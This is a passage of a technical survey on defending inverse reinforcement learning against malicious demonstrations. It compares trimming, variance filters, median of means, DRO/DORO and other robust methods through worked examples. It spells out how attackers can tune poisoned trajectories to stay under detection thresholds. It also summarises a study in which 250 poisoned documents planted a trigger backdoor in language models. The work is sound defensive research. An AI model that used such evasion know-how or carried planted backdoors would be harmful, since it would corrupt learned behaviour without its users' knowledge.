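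### Far away, in a cluster, or inside the normal spread

Now suppose that the malicious trajectories form a group whose average lies at a distance D from the honest average. Diakonikolas and Kane give an exact formula for the variance of such a mixture along the line joining the two averages:

(1 − δ) × (honest variance) + δ × (variance within the malicious group) + δ(1 − δ)D².

A filter checks for the last term. At δ = 10%, this term equals the honest variance σ² when D is 3.3σ, where the average shifts by 0.33σ. At δ = 1%, it equals σ² when D is 10σ, where the average shifts by 0.10σ.

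The next table gives the calculated shift, in units of σ, that remains with each estimator when 10% of the trajectories are malicious. The calculation assumes that only one feature matters, honest counts are normally distributed with a known σ, all malicious trajectories have the same count, and there is enough data to ignore sampling error.

| Estimator | D = 10σ | D = 3.3σ | D = 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
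| Mean | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Huber, cut-off 1.345σ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Biweight, cut-off 4.685σ | 0 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed likelihood, keeping 90% | 0 | 0.003 | 0.17 |

At 10σ, every robust estimator removes most of the harm, and two remove all of it. Most of Prasad and colleagues' experiments were of this easy kind. In one, the outliers had reversed labels and much more extreme features than the good data. Ordinary logistic regression got nearly every clean test label wrong as the number of features grew, while the robust fit's error rose only gradually with δ.

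The cluster at 3.3σ is harder to remove. Trimmed likelihood removes nearly all of it, but only because the calculation sets the correct share of trajectories to drop. A filter that allows twice the honest variance would leave the cluster in place, because the total variance is just under 1.9σ². Extra features also help the attacker. With 22 independent features, an honest trajectory typically lies 4.6σ from the average, give or take 0.7σ. A malicious trajectory that is 3.3σ out on one feature and otherwise normal lies about 5.8σ away, which is not unusual enough to identify it as malicious.

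At 1σ, none of the robust estimators beats the plain mean. They can't separate the malicious trajectories from the honest ones, and they discard or shrink honest data on the opposite side. But the attack does little harm at this distance, which fits the results on Alipanah and Pant's poster for close imitations of the expert.

When δ falls to 1%, every figure in the table shrinks to about a tenth or less. The cluster at 3.3σ now shifts the plain mean by 0.033σ, about the same as the standard error of the average of 1,000 honest trajectories (0.032σ). Even perfect detection would remove only that small shift, so with 1,000 demonstrations down-weighting is useful mainly against trajectories far outside the normal range. With 100,000 demonstrations, the standard error is only 0.003σ, and the same cluster becomes worth removing.

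A defender who knows σ can do better than the doubling rule. With 1,000 trajectories, chance alone changes the measured variance by about 4.5%, so a 9% increase would look suspicious. To stay below that level, a malicious group that varies as much as the honest trajectories must keep D under 1.0σ at δ = 10% and under 3.0σ at δ = 1%, which limits the shift to 0.10σ and 0.03σ. In practice, the defender needs a way to estimate the expert's variance, such as a small set of demonstrations from trusted people.

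### An average close to the expert's can contain strange trajectories

The similarity bound ρ in Alipanah's attack limits only the average of the malicious trajectories. Two attackers in CliffWorld can show why this matters for down-weighting.

The first attacker copies the expert in nine trajectories out of ten and walks straight off the cliff in the tenth. A trajectory that stays in the cliff can differ from the expert's by about 9.6 visits, so the attacker's average differs from the expert's by 0.96, which is within the bound ρ = 1. The second attacker reaches the same average by deviating a little in every trajectory. Ordinary MaxEnt IRL infers the same reward in both cases.

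A robust method would treat the two attackers very differently. If δ = 10%, the first attacker's wild trajectories make up 1% of the data and add 0.91 to the variance. Any rule that ignores trajectories more than, say, five visits from the average removes all of them. The second attacker adds only 0.08 to the variance, and the same rule removes no trajectories.

An attacker can spread the damage only so thinly on the grid, because a trajectory either visits a cliff square or doesn't. With ρ = 1, the attacker can move at most about 0.7 visits per trajectory from the goal to the cliff, in which case up to 70% of the malicious trajectories contain a cliff visit. Whether these stand out depends on how often the imperfect expert also falls off the cliff. An attacker who expected down-weighting would want to limit each trajectory's distance as well as the average distance, which would probably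 reduce the damage.

### Trimming the two-route data

In the two-route example, the malicious trajectories copy a rare honest behaviour, taking the risky route. The standard deviation across honest trips is only 0.14, so a single risky trip lies 7σ from the honest average. By that measure, the malicious trips and the expert's own risky trips are both distant outliers.

Trimmed likelihood drops risky trips first because they are the least probable under the fitted model. The table gives the calculated θ for different malicious shares and amounts of trimming. The correct θ is −3.89.

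| Malicious share δ | No trimming | Trim 1% | Trim 5% | Trim 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.89 | −4.58 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 1% | −3.48 | −3.89 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 5% | −2.60 | −2.76 | −3.89 | −∞ |
| 10% | −2.01 | −2.10 | −2.56 | −3.89 |

The estimate is exact only when the user trims the right share. Trimming about two percentage points too much removes every risky trip, so trimming 10% is safe only if the true malicious share is above 8.2%. When the malicious share is small or possibly zero, trimming too little is safer than trimming too much. At δ = 1%, not trimming causes an error of 0.41 units, while trimming 5% makes the estimate useless.

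In real software the penalty would stay finite. Prasad and colleagues restrict θ to a permitted range, and most programs have a similar limit or a term that discourages large weights. That limit or term, rather than the demonstrations, then determines the penalty.

The filter for excess variance has the same difficulty. Suppose it allows twice the honest variance. Below a malicious share of about 2.1%, it does nothing, and θ rises with the share to as high as −3.16. Just above that share, one round of the reweighting version sets the weight of every risky trip to zero. A version that removed risky trips one at a time would stop once the variance fell below the limit, leaving θ at about −3.16 whatever the malicious share. A tighter limit would give a better estimate. But for a feature that is either 0 or 1, the variance is the rate times one minus the rate, so anyone who knows the honest variance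 exactly already knows how often experts take the risky route.

Prasad and colleagues suggest choosing the assumed δ from the data by fitting the model with several values and comparing the fitted models in a tournament. For each pair, they count how often the outcomes to which the first model assigns a higher probability than the second occur in held-out data. The model whose prediction is closer to that frequency wins. In their linear regression experiments, the tournament did about as well as knowing the true share.

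The tournament would fail in the two-route example because the held-out trips are contaminated too. At δ = 10%, 11.8% of them are risky, which is exactly what the model fitted without trimming predicts. That model therefore wins every match, and the tournament returns −2.01. The tournament works only if no candidate model can reproduce the outliers, but a simple reward model can reproduce any mixture of the two routes.

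### How many blocks a median of means needs

The median of means avoids judging trajectories one by one, but it needs more than twice as many blocks as there are malicious trajectories. If a share δ of the trajectories is malicious, each block must therefore contain fewer than 1/(2δ) trajectories. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) applies the same reasoning to learning in general.

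With 20 demonstrations, two of them malicious, at least five blocks are necessary. If there are four blocks of five and the malicious demonstrations spoil two, the median of the block averages is the midpoint between the two middle averages, and the attacker can control one of them. Five blocks of four leave at least three clean blocks.

Blocks can be a little larger if they are drawn at random. *K-bMOM* (2020), a paper on clustering, draws each block at random from the whole dataset, so the same data point can appear in several blocks. A block of size B is then clean with probability (1 − δ)^B, which must exceed one half. This allows up to six trajectories per block at δ = 10% and 68 at δ = 1%, compared with four and 49 under the worst-case rule. Liu and colleagues' limit of 1/(3δ) for behaviour cloning is stricter than both, allowing three and 33.

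Block sizes close to the random limit are impractical, though, because barely more than half of the blocks are clean. The bound in *K-bMOM* implies that at δ = 10%, a 99% chance that most blocks are clean takes about 95 draws with blocks of four and about 2,330 with blocks of six.

Guidelines designed for naturally extreme data can be badly wrong when someone attacks the dataset. Prasad and colleagues use a median of means for heavy-tailed data and choose the number of blocks based only on the desired confidence. For 99% confidence, their rule gives 17 blocks. In the worst case, the median then tolerates at most eight malicious trajectories, however large the dataset is.

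At a malicious share of 1%, the method does fairly well in the two-route example. With 1,000 trips, ten of them malicious, 21 blocks of about 47 trips satisfy the worst-case rule. The median block most likely contains one risky trip, which gives θ = −3.83, much closer to the truth than the −3.48 from the plain average. But the estimate is coarse, because the median block must contain a whole number of risky trips. On clean data, the median block has about a one in seven chance of containing none, which makes the estimated penalty infinite.

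### From a small feature error to a large reward error

Robust statistics offers guarantees about the average feature counts, but the user wants an accurate reward, and the same error in the average can cause very different errors in θ. If experts split evenly between the two routes, an error of one percentage point changes θ by 0.04. If experts take the risky route 2% of the time, overestimating that rate by one point changes θ by 0.41, underestimating it by one point changes θ by 0.70, and underestimating it by two points makes the penalty infinite.

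Prasad and colleagues prove a bound for exponential families that includes this effect. It is the nearest thing to a ready-made guarantee for MaxEnt IRL in an environment without randomness. With enough data, the error in θ from the plug-in method is at most of order

√δ × √τ_u / τ_ℓ,

leaving out constants and a slowly growing factor for the number of features. Here τ_ℓ and τ_u are the smallest and largest variances that a combination of features can have under any permitted θ. The bound also requires that δ stay below an unspecified constant, and that the feature counts not have very heavy tails.

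Rare behaviour makes τ_ℓ very small. If θ in the two-route example can range from −5 to 0, the variance ranges from 0.0066 to 0.25, and the bound is about 75√δ. The bound is 7.5 at δ = 1% and 24 at δ = 10%, both larger than the five-unit width of the range of θ. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful here, even when malicious trajectories are rare.

The effect on behaviour is milder, as long as the machine stays in the environment where the demonstrations took place. If a policy matches the estimated feature counts, the error in its true value depends on the error in those counts, as in Alipanah's value formula, and not on τ_ℓ. If a risky trip scores −10 and a safe one 0, a filter that removes every honest risky trip raises the policy's value by only 0.2 points, and an infinite penalty on risky trips does no harm as long as a safe route is always available.

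Errors in θ do more harm when the machine reuses the reward elsewhere, because the feature counts of the new routes multiply each error. At δ = 1%, the uncorrected penalty is 3.48 per risky segment instead of 3.89. Suppose a route in another city has ten risky segments and saves time worth 36 units. Its true penalty is 38.9, so a driver should avoid it. The inferred penalty is only 34.8, so the planner takes it and loses 2.9 units. Too much down-weighting causes the opposite problem. A machine with an infinite penalty would refuse to take the only road to a hospital if that road had one risky segment.

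### Does the share matter, or the number?

All of these calculations depend on the malicious share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for one kind of attack on language models, the number of malicious examples matters and their share hardly does. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

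The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, because the larger models trained on up to 20 times more clean text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

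In MaxEnt IRL with ordinary features, by contrast, a fixed number of malicious trips has less effect as the dataset grows. With 100 risky trips from an attacker, θ is −2.01 in a dataset of 1,000 trips, −3.48 in 10,000 and −3.84 in 100,000. Honest trips dilute the malicious ones because both affect the same weight. In the language-model experiments, the clean documents did not contain the trigger, so they presumably had little effect on how the model responded to it. That attack also left the model's behaviour unchanged when the trigger was absent, whereas Alipanah's attack aims to lower average performance.

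Another difference is that a language model learns step by step from batches of text, whereas the order of the demonstrations has no effect on a MaxEnt fit. Souly and colleagues found that packing many poisoned examples into each batch made the attack less efficient. They tested only simple behaviours and left open whether more complex ones would need more poisoned examples.

An IRL attacker can get closer to the backdoor case by targeting a place honest demonstrators never visit. Suppose the reward has a separate weight for turning left at a junction that only malicious drivers reach, and the fit starts with the equivalent of one imaginary trip in each direction. Ten malicious left turns then give a weight of ln 11 ≈ 2.4, and 250 give 5.5. These weights depend on the absolute number of malicious trips, so they are the same whether the rest of the dataset contains a thousand trips or a million.

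The task can also affect whether a vanishing share is enough. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who alters the rewards a learner receives during ordinary reinforcement learning to make it adopt a chosen policy. For tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they give a test for whether some change to the reward weights would make the attacker's policy the best one in every state it visits, while leaving the reward for that policy's own actions unchanged.

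If such a change exists, the attacker has to tamper only while the learner is still trying other actions, and the total tampering becomes a vanishing share of the training. If it doesn't, any successful attack needs an amount of tampering that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard learner with no protection. An attacker who corrupts a fixed set of demonstrations can't reduce the tampering in this way, because the learner never starts producing the attacker's data by itself. Still, the result suggests that no single value of δ is likely to be safe for all tasks.

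### Experiments with crafted trajectories

A direct test would make the calculations more convincing. It would need a method that infers a reward, a way of down-weighting, and trajectories designed to mislead the method. Each published experiment lacks at least one of these.

Two sets of experiments, Alipanah's and an earlier one in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), attack MaxEnt IRL without defending it. The 2020 paper treats the attack as a game between people who want different things from the same robot. The robot pools everyone's trajectories, runs MaxEnt IRL and maximises the inferred reward. In the test, two people provide one trajectory each, and a solver looks for the trajectory that gets the first person the most of what they want, given how the robot learns. The paper uses this to show that demonstrating one's real preferences is not always the best strategy. But the strategic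 person controls half the data, so no estimator can tell which of the two trajectories to down-weight.

Other experiments include a defence but don't infer a reward. Hussein and colleagues' method, which learns a policy, gave zero weight to demonstrations with reversed actions. *Divide and Repair* (2023) also deals with an adversary who demonstrates incorrect trajectories to mislead the learner. It splits each trajectory into parts and repairs or discards those that look wrong, based on where and when things happen. This could keep the good parts of a demonstration that would be lost if the whole demonstration had a single weight, and could catch an attacker who behaves well except at one junction. But it is an imitation learning method and doesn't compute a robust average for fitting a reward.

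The third kind of experiment combines reward inference with weighting but has no attacker. Zheng, Liu and Ni's 2014 method was tested this way, as was the one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. The latter builds a model of each demonstrator's shortcomings into MaxEnt IRL, allowing for a biased idea of the reward as well as inconsistent actions, and its tests used imperfect simulated and human demonstrators. The allowance for bias is relevant because a malicious demonstrator also has a consistently wrong reward, but a model of honest shortcomings may not fit someone who is trying to look competent.

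Alipanah's setup would suit the missing test because the code and both grid worlds already exist. The tester would insert a weighting step before the fit and repeat the runs at δ = 1%, 5% and 10%. A fair test would also need an attacker who knows about the weighting and limits how far each trajectory strays, plus a run on clean data to measure how much the weighting worsens the results when nobody is attacking.

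## Honest demonstrations that look like outliers

Correct behaviour can fit the rest of the data badly simply because it is rare. If the learned reward loses such behaviour through down-weighting, the average score from a run on clean data may not show which behaviour was lost.

### What the reward loses

Suppose an expert crosses a river by bridge on 800 of 1,000 trips and by tunnel on the other 200, purely out of habit. MaxEnt IRL treats frequency as a sign of reward, so even without trimming it gives the tunnel a weight of −1.39 relative to the bridge. Dropping the worst-fitting 10% of trips lowers that weight to −2.08, and dropping 20% lowers it to minus infinity. If the bridge closes, a planner trained on all the data still ranks the tunnel above a dangerous ford that the expert never used. After 20% trimming, it has no basis for ranking one above the other. Alipanah's honest CliffWorld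 trajectories also split into several small clusters, so a rule that kept only the largest cluster would discard honest demonstrations too.

Recoveries from danger are rare because experts seldom get into danger. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 trips hit ice and skid, and the driver steers into the skid in 18 of them and brakes in two. The full data give braking a weight of ln(2/18) = −2.2. A filter that removes trips with unusual feature counts would probably remove all 20, and the weight would stay at its starting value, usually zero. The car would learn to avoid ice but would not learn how to respond to a skid. Scoring each action against the alternatives in the same state, as Zheng, Liu and Ni did in 2014, avoids most of this problem. Steering into the skid is the usual choice once a car is skidding, so it fits well even if skids are rare.

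The hardest case is demonstrators whose preferences differ from the majority's. Suppose 1,000 people each record one walk through a building. 900 prefer the stairs and take them 95% of the time, while 100 prefer the ramp and take it 95% of the time. The correct weight on stairs is 2.94 for the majority and −2.94 for the minority. MaxEnt IRL infers 1.82 from the pooled data, and trimming 10% raises this to 3.07. Trimming makes the reward worse for the minority, but the reward learned with equal weighting also favors the stairs.

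### Giving poorly fitted data more weight

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) takes the opposite approach. It fits the model to the least favourable dataset that is still reasonably close to the real one:

min over θ, max over Q near P, of E_Q[ℓ(θ; τ)],

where P is the distribution of the training data, Q is an alternative to it and ℓ is the loss, which for MaxEnt IRL is −ln P(τ). In the version called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), this means minimising the average loss on the worst-fitting share α of the data. If every group makes up at least a share α, no group's average loss can exceed that figure, and nobody has to record who belongs to which group.

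A single formula covers both approaches. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average loss with

(1/t)·ln[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(t·ℓᵢ)],

which gives each example a weight proportional to exp(t·ℓᵢ). Suppose nine trajectories have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 4. With equal weights, each counts for 10%. At t = −1, the odd trajectory counts for 0.55%, and at t = +1 it counts for 69%. The extreme versions are trimming 10%, which gives it no weight, and CVaR with α = 10%, which gives it all the weight. The loss is the same in every case, and nothing in the data indicates which sign of t is right.

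In the two-route example, tilting divides the ordinary θ by 1 + t, for t > −1. On clean data, t = −0.5 doubles the penalty on the risky route, as Wang and colleagues' weights would with β = 1, and t = +1 halves it to 1.95. A journal version, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021), gives conditions under which the problem is convex for positive t. There is no such guarantee for negative t, so a fit that uses it to suppress outliers can settle on the wrong group.

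Negative tilting worked well against random errors. In a drug-discovery task with 40% of the target values corrupted, its prediction error was 1.10, versus 1.78 for Huber's loss and 1.07 for a fit to the clean data alone. Li, Beirami and colleagues left adversarial corruption to future work. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan later got similar benefits when processing one example at a time, including in a regression with adversarial outliers (*Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, 2025).

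### Dropping the worst data, then emphasising the next worst

DRO's weakness is that it also gives outliers more weight. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. After they removed the 1,000 worst-fitting of 5,049 training examples, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO's performance deteriorated again, while that of ordinary training barely changed.

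Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), combines the two rules at every training step. It sorts a batch by loss, drops a fixed share with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. The table compares the four rules on the 1,000 walks. Trimming and DORO both drop 10%, and the two DRO rules use α = 10%. The last two columns give each group's average loss, so lower is better.

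| Rule | Weight on stairs | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.82 | 0.24 | 1.88 |
| Trimming | 3.07 | 0.20 | 2.96 |
| DRO | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DORO | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

DRO treats the groups equally by predicting both no better than a coin toss. All 100 walks that DORO drops took the ramp, but it gives extra weight to the 40 ramp walks that remain, so its result is close to DRO's. In the two-route example with 10% malicious trips, DRO infers no penalty on the risky route. DORO infers −1.39, which matches what DRO would infer from clean data but is still far from the correct −3.89.

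Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on classification tasks, not on demonstrations. The table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, on the group it classified least accurately.

| Task | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA, blond hair in photographs | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

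The gains over CVaR are fairly consistent, but the confidence intervals overlap for the last task. Zhai and colleagues also chose the settings and final models using data with group labels, which a practitioner may not have. They found no satisfactory way to choose a model without those labels.

DORO's guarantees assume that the user drops at least as much data as is bad, that every group makes up at least a share α, and that the losses don't have very heavy tails. If only the variance of the losses is limited, the error for CVaR is of order √δ, which Zhai and colleagues prove is the best possible. These assumptions don't protect a small group that fits worse than the malicious data. If such a group makes up 3% of the data and DORO drops 5%, DORO can remove the whole group before the DRO step.

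*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filtering to a smoother form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) treat corrupted training data and later changes in conditions as separate problems, and prove that an efficient algorithm achieves an error of order √δ. But their version of DRO amounts to ordinary fitting plus a penalty on large weights, so it doesn't give a neglected group extra influence.

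A machine can keep several possible rewards, rather than fitting one reward to everyone, and choose a policy that performs acceptably under all of them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for training policies that balance average performance against risk across a distribution of possible rewards. The method outperformed leading imitation methods when demonstrations were ambiguous. In the building, a machine could infer one reward with the unusual walks and another without them, then look for a route that avoids both stairs and a long detour.

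### Keeping the good parts of a demonstration

As in *Divide and Repair*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, judge the parts of a demonstration separately. The parts are subtasks, such as picking up a coffee pod or closing the machine's lid, and the method has four steps:

1. Train a network to imitate the demonstrations, and give low weight to any with unusual actions, paths or end states.
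2. Split every demonstration into subtasks.
3. For each subtask, fit a normal distribution to the network's internal features, using only the demonstrations that the first step rated as good.
4. Score each recorded subtask by its average distance from that distribution, and drop a chosen number of the worst.

The simulated tests of GiB used demonstrations from an expert and from five people with no technical background. The average success rate over four tasks was 65% with all the data, 71% after removing every demonstration known to be bad, and 73% with GiB. In a seven-step kitchen task, the corresponding rates were 79%, 77%, and 87%. The bad demonstrations seem to have contained something useful, at least on that task.

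Sojib and colleagues tested GiB on a real robot arm, using 40 good demonstrations and 20 that imitated common mistakes. GiB completed the whole task 70% of the time, compared with 45% for a method that removes whole demonstrations and 15% for training on all the data. However, training on just the 40 good demonstrations also gave 15%, which is hard to explain because removing whole demonstrations perfectly would leave exactly those 40. They ran 20 trials for each of the 15% figures and 40 for the others.

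They also tested whether the first step would mistake a second strategy for an error. In 20 demonstrations the robot picked up a pot by its left handle, in 20 by its right handle, and the other 20 contained errors. The first step identified all the bad demonstrations and kept both strategies. But each strategy made up a third of the data, so the result is weak evidence about how the step would treat a strategy that makes up 3%. The evidence on recoveries is a single recording, in which the distance score peaked as the robot nudged a coffee pod upright, and the score fell over the next 200 steps. GiB doesn't detect such recoveries automatically and could discard a subtask that contains one.

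GiB produces a policy, but partial weighting could also work for IRL. The likelihood in maximum causal entropy IRL is a product over individual actions, so one can fit the reward without the actions in a bad subtask. Subtracting that subtask's feature counts from the total would be a mistake, because the average would then describe trajectories that skip part of the task.

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, select good portions in another way. The user lists features to minimize, such as a lunar lander's distance from the landing pad, and the learner tries to beat each demonstration on every feature by a margin. Once it beats a demonstration by that margin on one feature, the demonstration stops influencing what it learns about that feature. This would remove most of the influence of an attacker who is bad at everything, but a fast, reckless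 driver would still push the learner towards speed. This method also learns only a policy.

### Learning from failures and comparisons

If somebody can label a trajectory as a failure, it can be more useful than a missing one. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, introduced what they believed was the first IRL method to learn from successes and failures together. It matches the average feature counts of the successes, as usual, and adds a second weight for each feature k:

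w_k = (the model's average of k − the failures' average of k)/λ.

If failed trajectories come close to people more often than the model's trajectories do, the added weight on closeness is negative. The constant λ starts large and then shrinks, so failures have almost no effect at first. Because the fit still has to match the successes, failures mainly affect the parts of θ that the successes don't determine. They would make no difference in the two-route example, where successful trips alone determine θ.

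In a simulation where a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle, ordinary IRL inferred a flat reward around the obstacle, while the new method inferred a low one. Shiarlis and colleagues then used 47 expert trajectories of a real robot moving politely around people. For safety, they recorded 59 failures in a simulator, where they deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. The expert's true reward was unknown, so they inferred one from the real data and treated it as the truth. The new method scored clearly higher than ordinary IRL on this reward.

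The method depends on correct labels. A correctly labelled malicious trajectory is useful evidence, but labelling a rare good strategy as a failure could do more harm than discarding it, because the method then pushes the reward away from that strategy.

Comparisons can also protect rare behaviour. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes LEOPARD, a method that turns all feedback into rankings. Good demonstrations rank above the learner's own behaviour, bad demonstrations rank below it, and people can add comparisons between pairs. A person could therefore rank a recovery above a crash even if the data contain only one of each. LEOPARD then fits a neural reward function to these rankings and trains a policy on it.

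Brown and colleagues tested four simulated tasks with 16 random seeds each, using feedback generated from the true reward. With half the feedback from preferences and half from good demonstrations, LEOPARD beat both alternatives on every task. On HalfCheetah, for example, it scored 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the best alternative. Adding bad demonstrations had mixed results:

| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
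|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| Preferences and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Bad demonstrations may have helped in Cliff Walking, where the main danger is easy to demonstrate, but the difference of 303 is only about 1.4 standard errors. They hurt performance in Ant, perhaps because the total amount of feedback was fixed, so each bad demonstration replaced a good one. LEOPARD also assumes its labels are correct, so a malicious trajectory labeled as a good demonstration would rank above everything the learner does.

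### Choosing the cut-off without knowing δ

All of these methods need some indication of how much of the data to treat as unreliable. *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning* (2019) needs only an upper limit, and cites a range of 1–10% for outliers in routine datasets, with more in carelessly collected ones. Those figures describe ordinary errors, so they are a poor guide to how much bad data an attacker might add.

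A user with a small set of trusted demonstrations can try several cut-offs and reject any that would discard more than one or two per cent of the set. In the two-route example, 100 trusted trips would contain about two risky ones, give or take 1.4. This is enough to show that a risky share of 11.8% is suspicious, but not enough to show that 3% is. The set also has to be large enough to include rare behaviour. If honest drivers take a risky route 2% of the time, 50 trusted trips have a 36% chance of containing no example, and 150 trips still have a 5% chance. The best evidence for using trusted data is Pan and colleagues' test of LEOS-IL, which needed only one checked pair but relied on knowing the share of good demonstrations.

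Records of who supplied each trajectory, which ILEED relies on, can also help here. Suppose 100 drivers record ten trips each, and ten of them are malicious and always take the risky route. Dropping every driver with three or more risky trips removes all the attackers, and an honest driver has less than a 0.1% chance of being dropped. The inferred θ is then very close to the correct −3.89, with no need to guess δ. Attackers who know the rule can avoid being dropped by taking the risky route only twice each, but this raises θ only to −3.23, compared with −2.01 without the rule.

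*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) cites theoretical results that support this, for data that arrive in batches of n, where a share δ of the batches is bad. The error due to the bad batches is of order δ√(ln(1/δ)/n), so batches of 100 reduce it tenfold compared with single data points. But these results assume that all honest batches come from the same distribution, so a driver who lives on the risky route would look just like an attacker, although the records at least show whom to ask. As with ILEED, an attacker with many accounts would defeat the rule.

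The third option is to vary the trimming share and watch the reward. With the seven taxi trips, dropping the worst-fitting one cuts the average from 10 hard left turns to 5. Dropping two gives 4.4 or 5.6, because two subsets tie, and dropping three gives 5 again. The large first change followed by small ones suggests a single outlier. Jain and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure with a guarantee:

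1. Run the estimator for a series of assumed shares, each slightly smaller than the last.
2. For each share, calculate the largest error the estimator could make if that share were high enough.
3. Choose the smallest share whose estimate agrees, within those errors, with the estimates for all larger shares.

The resulting error is at most about three times what it would be if the user knew δ. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) gives another method that doesn't need the true share and still achieves the best possible order of error.

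Step 2 requires knowing how much honest data vary, and Jain and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. In their example, every honest value is zero and an attacker changes just over 10% of them to some other value. The result can look exactly like an honest dataset in which 10% of the values really are different. If the user knows neither the honest spread nor δ, no procedure can give a good estimate in both the attacked and the honest case. The same problem arises with the people who took the ramp, since the data would be identical if they were attackers.

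In the two-route example, a sweep fails at δ = 10% because the inferred penalty keeps growing as the trimming share rises and never levels off. Some published sweeps did have a clear optimum, but the researchers judged them by the finished model's performance, which a practitioner may not know, rather than by whether a reward had stopped changing. DORO did best on CelebA when it dropped 0.5% of the data, and GiB did best on one task when it dropped 40 of about 140 subtasks.

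Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related problem, learning from a fixed dataset that includes rewards. They prove that when the data don't cover every relevant situation, no method can adapt to an unknown δ. Expert demonstrations usually have such gaps, because experts avoid the situations where mistakes happen. Varying the trimming share can still show which trajectories are worth checking by hand. In the building, raising it from 0 to 10% moves the weight on stairs from 1.82 to 3.07, and all 100 of the discarded walks took the ramp. Asking a few of those people why they took the ramp would settle whether their walks were honest demonstrations, which the statistics cannot determine.
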